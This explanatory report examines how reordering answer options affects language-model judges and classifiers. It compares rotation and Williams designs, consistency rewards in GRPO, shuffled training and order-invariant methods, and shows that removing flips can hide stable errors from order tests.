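In Khan and L (2026), *Maya a1*, averaging over orders barely improved accuracy. Laya, a small model that classifies messages by choosing among listed options, changed its answer on 25.8% of 951 questions when the researchers reordered the options. A vote over about four orders per question raised its accuracy only from 69.1% to 69.7%. About half of its errors were on questions where its answer never changed. On questions where its answer did change, it was right only 42% of the time, so the vote often went to a wrong option.

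### Which orders to use

Six items have 720 possible orders, so a developer has to choose a few. Developers usually choose rotation, which puts every item in every position once. Yuan and Yuan show in *Rotation Is Not Enough* (2026) that rotation leaves other relations between items unbalanced, such as which of two comes first. The rotations of four items are ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, and A comes before B in three of them. A *Williams design*, which statisticians developed for experiments where one treatment may affect the next, avoids this imbalance with the same number of orders. For four items, it gives ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB.

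| Relation | Four rotations | Williams design |
|---|---|---|
| Each item in each position | once | once |
| A before B | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| B before C | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| C before D | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| D before A | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| A next to B | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| A next to C | never | 2 of 4 |

The imbalance matters if the model has a *precedence cycle*, in which A gains from coming before B, B from coming before C, C from coming before D, and D from coming before A. A simple preference for early positions cancels out over the rotations, but a cycle does not. Suppose a cycle makes a judge give A a 60% probability in each rotation of ABCD and 40% in each of their reversals, with the rest going to B. A tester who rotates ABCD will see the judge pick A every time, while one who rotates DCBA will see it pick B every time. Both will report a perfectly stable judge, although their results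 contradict each other. In a Williams design with an even number of items, every order appears together with its reverse, so the cycle cancels out of the average.

An audit therefore shares the blind spots of the orders it samples. Yuan and Yuan prove that, averaged over random starting orders,

disagreement the audit detects = total variation across all orders − error that remains after averaging

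Here the error is the squared distance between the average over the chosen orders and the average over all orders. If averaging over a set of orders doesn't cancel an order effect, comparing judgments across those same orders won't detect it either.

In practice, rotation missed a fairly small share of the variation. On questions with six options, it detected 86% to 95% of the variation in the seven models tested, while a Williams design detected 91% to 98%. For Qwen3.8-27B, averaging over rotations left 13.5% of the variation in the prediction, compared with 5.2% for a Williams design and about 16.6% for six random orders. Starting from a different order changed 14.2% of that model's answers after averaging over rotations and 9.7% after averaging over a Williams design.

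The effect on accuracy was less clear. Across the seven models, the Williams design was 0.69 percentage points more accurate than rotation, but the difference was not statistically significant at the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Their planned test of whether precedence cycles explain rotation's disadvantage was also inconclusive. Still, a Williams design needs no more calls than rotation when the number of items is even. When the number is odd, balancing the orders this way takes twice as many calls, for example by using every rotation and its reverse.

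When the budget doesn't allow one call per item in the list, a smaller audit can miss some answers that depend on order. Khan and L found that testing two random orders revealed 56% of the five-option questions on which Laya's answer changed across five rotations, and testing four revealed 92%.

### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Averaging multiplies the cost of every verdict, whereas training is a one-time cost. In GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, a model writes several replies to a prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the above-average replies more likely. GRPO normally treats two orders of the same item as unrelated prompts, so it doesn't specifically penalize a judge for contradicting itself. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, compare each reply with the replies to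 all orders of the item and add a reward for agreement. For two answers, apart from small terms for length and format,

reward for each verdict = ±1 for correctness ± 1 for agreement with the verdict in the other order

A judge earns 4 points in total if it is right in both orders, 0 if it is wrong in both, and −2 if it is right in only one. It therefore earns more for being wrong in both orders than for being right in one, whereas a reward based on correctness alone would do the opposite. *Towards Order Fairness* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by giving less credit to groups of replies that are consistently wrong.

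The table shows Permutation-Aware GRPO results for Llama-3.1-8B on three sets of paired answers. The researchers report accuracy, consistency (the share of pairs with the same verdict in both orders) and consistent accuracy (the share judged correctly in both). The flip rate is 100% minus consistency, and the share of stable errors is consistency minus consistent accuracy.

| Before → after training | MT-Bench | PreferenceBench | RewardBench |
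|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.6% → 77.6% | 60.8% → 86.2% | 60.5% → 71.0% |
| Consistency | 25.2% → 88.0% | 22.6% → 87.2% | 31.5% → 82.7% |
| Consistent accuracy | 22.2% → 71.7% | 22.1% → 79.8% | 26.2% → 62.3% |
| Stable errors | 3.0% → 16.3% | 0.5% → 7.4% | 5.3% → 20.4% |
| Share of errors that flips catch | 93% → 27% | 99% → 46% | 87% → 30% |

The trained judge is much more accurate, but an order test now misses most of its errors. Stable verdicts are also less trustworthy. On MT-Bench, 12% of them were wrong before training and 19% afterward.

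Most of the improvement in accuracy came from learning which answers were correct, since ordinary GRPO alone raised MT-Bench accuracy to 75.7%. The effect of training for consistency has to be measured against similar training without the consistency component, and two other studies allow that comparison. *J1* (2025) added a reward for consistent verdicts to a judge that had already trained on both orders of each pair. *J4R* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) rewarded only correct verdicts but, like Zheng and colleagues, compared replies across orders. Its baseline was ordinary GRPO with the correct answer first in half the pairs.

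| Study and test set | Accuracy | Flip rate | Stable errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, MT-Bench | 75.7% → 77.6% | 19.4% → 12.0% | 15.2% → 16.3% |
| *J1*, PPE Correctness | about 58% in both | 36.8% → 28.7% | 24.1% → 27.4% |
| Xu and colleagues, JudgeBench | 65.3% → 66.3% | 26.6% → 18.9% | 21.4% → 24.3% |

Flip rates fell by seven to eight points in all three comparisons, while accuracy rose by two points at most. The error rate equals the stable errors plus half the flip rate, so stable errors increase whenever accuracy rises by less than half the fall in flips, as it did here. The increases are approximate because some of the published figures are inconsistent by about a point. Such increases are not inevitable, since the consistency reward in *J1* reduced stable errors on JudgeBench from 30.3% to 28.6%.

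### Shuffling the options during training

A developer can also shuffle the options each time the model sees a training question, without changing the reward. Khan and L fine-tuned Laya this way on 2,818 questions, which reduced its flip rate from 25.8% to 7.2%. Training on the same questions without shuffling reduced it to 11.4%, so most of the improvement came from the additional training. Across training runs, the flip rate averaged 8.5% with shuffling and 11.3% without, but the two ranges overlapped, so the effect of shuffling is uncertain.

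Accuracy rose from 69.1% to 86.3% with shuffling and to 86.6% without it. The model with shuffling made far fewer mistakes than the original Laya, but only 29% of them were on questions where its answer changed, compared with 49% for the original.

In one example, a customer writes in Bengali that a server error occurs when uploading images. The original model answered "billing", "technical" and "other" in the three orders. After training with shuffled options, it answered "billing" every time, although the correct answer was "technical". The paper prints four questions whose answers stopped changing, and on three of them the trained model gave the same wrong answer in every order. These four may not represent the other questions, because none is in English and three are in Bengali, Korean and Hindi, where the trained model remained weak.

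Training may also leave a bias toward certain positions that ordinary questions don't reveal. When Khan and L gave twelve options the same description, the original model gave the most likely position 4.9 times the probability of the least likely. The ratio was 2.2 after training with shuffling and 1.4 after training without it.

### Designs in which order cannot matter

The surest way to remove order effects is to score each answer without showing the model the others. *J1* includes such a judge, which gives every answer a score from 0 to 10. On PPE Correctness, the 8-billion-parameter version scored the correct answer higher in 53.8% of pairs, tied in 9.4% and was wrong in the remaining 36.8%. Counting each tie as half right gives an accuracy of 58.5%, almost the same as that of the judge trained with the consistency reward to compare both answers. But swapping the answers cannot expose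 any of the scoring judge's errors. The comparing judge had fewer errors that swapping could not expose, with 27.4% of pairs wrong in both orders. A tie or a narrow gap between the scoring judge's two scores can still serve as a warning, since it suggests a close decision.

Scoring options separately can reduce accuracy because the model never compares them directly. *Consider, Then Choose* (Huang, Teng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise called Runoff for models that choose an option without writing any text. The model first scores each option alone. It keeps the highest-scoring options that together hold 99% of the probability, with a minimum of three. It then compares them in a list ranked by those scores and in every rotation of that list. The original order is never used, so it can't affect the answer. The table averages the results for Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B over five data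 sets.

| Method | Flip rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All options in one list | 18.6% | 68.3% |
| Average over all rotations | 9.3% | 70.3% |
| Each option scored alone | 0% | 63.3% |
| Runoff | 0% | 69.0% |

Runoff passes every order test, yet it is wrong on 31% of the questions, almost as often as the model that reads a single list. A method with a flip rate of zero can also still have position bias. When the researchers tested a simpler version of Runoff that compared the leading options only once, in ranked order, the flip rate was still zero but accuracy fell to 67.3%. They think the likely cause is the model's usual position bias, which in that version always favored the option ranked first. Runoff avoids this by putting each leading option in every position once.

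Other designs change the model itself. One group, which includes Set-LLM by Egressy and Stühmer, gives every option the same position numbers and prevents the model from using one option when it processes another. According to Huang, Teng and colleagues, this keeps the model from comparing the options and tends to reduce accuracy.

The loss of accuracy can be small, however. Khan and L trained a version of Laya with a similar layout, in which options cannot influence one another until the last two layers. Reordering the options changed its answer on 0.5% of the questions, and it was 86.0% accurate. The version trained only with shuffling changed its answer on 7.2% and was 86.3% accurate. Both were wrong about 14% of the time, but the version with the new layout changed its answer on only about five questions, so an order test could catch at most 4% of its errors. These error rates depend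 on labels written by a language model, though a second model agreed with 94% to 99% of the English labels.

An order test can still show whether a system meant to ignore order actually does. Yuan and Yuan tested their own variant of the method from *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*. The variant gave different answers for 32% to 60% of the pairs of orders they compared, because reordering the options also changed their letters. The variant also reduced Gemma-4-31B's accuracy from 69.8% to 63.4%.

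### Fewer errors or more warnings?

A developer could reply that a flip is itself a sign of error, so removing flips is worthwhile even if it makes the test less useful. This argument is convincing when nobody reviews the verdicts. For example, developers often use judges to provide rewards for training other models, and a judge that depends on order can reward the wrong answer. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), changing the order of the answers moved the accuracy of one existing judge, RRM-7B, by 46.2 points on one test set, while the paper's own judge was much less sensitive to order.

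The MT-Bench results above also suggest that training helps when people can review some verdicts. Suppose reviewers correct every flipped verdict they check. The untrained Llama judge makes about 40 errors per 100 pairs, and checking two flips removes one error on average. After Permutation-Aware GRPO, checking all 12 flips leaves 16 errors, while reviewers would have to check 48 pairs to reach that number with the untrained judge.

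But that comparison reflects everything the judge learned in training, not just consistency. After ordinary GRPO, checking all 19 flips would leave 15 errors, one fewer than with Permutation-Aware GRPO. Training for consistency saves about seven reviews per 100 pairs but leaves about one more error uncaught. This is a good trade if reviews are expensive, but a poor one if a single missed error would do great harm. In the *J1* comparison, the consistency reward saved about eight reviews but left three more errors uncaught.

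*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), a study of judges that score answers against written criteria, found that removing position bias left other biases in place and did not necessarily improve agreement with human ratings.

Averaging avoids part of this trade-off if the developer stores the verdict from each order, because the disagreements remain visible. Training removes them before anyone can record them. Developers who choose a training method because it lowers the flip rate also need labeled examples to check whether the verdicts that used to flip are now correct or consistently wrong.

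A tester can recover some of the lost signal by changing the input in a way the model did not train on. Zheng and colleagues trained their judge on swaps that always labeled the first answer A and the second B. On PreferenceBench, its verdict stayed the same for 87.2% of pairs under such a swap. The figure was 66.9% when the answers changed places but kept their letters, and 62.8% when only the letters changed.
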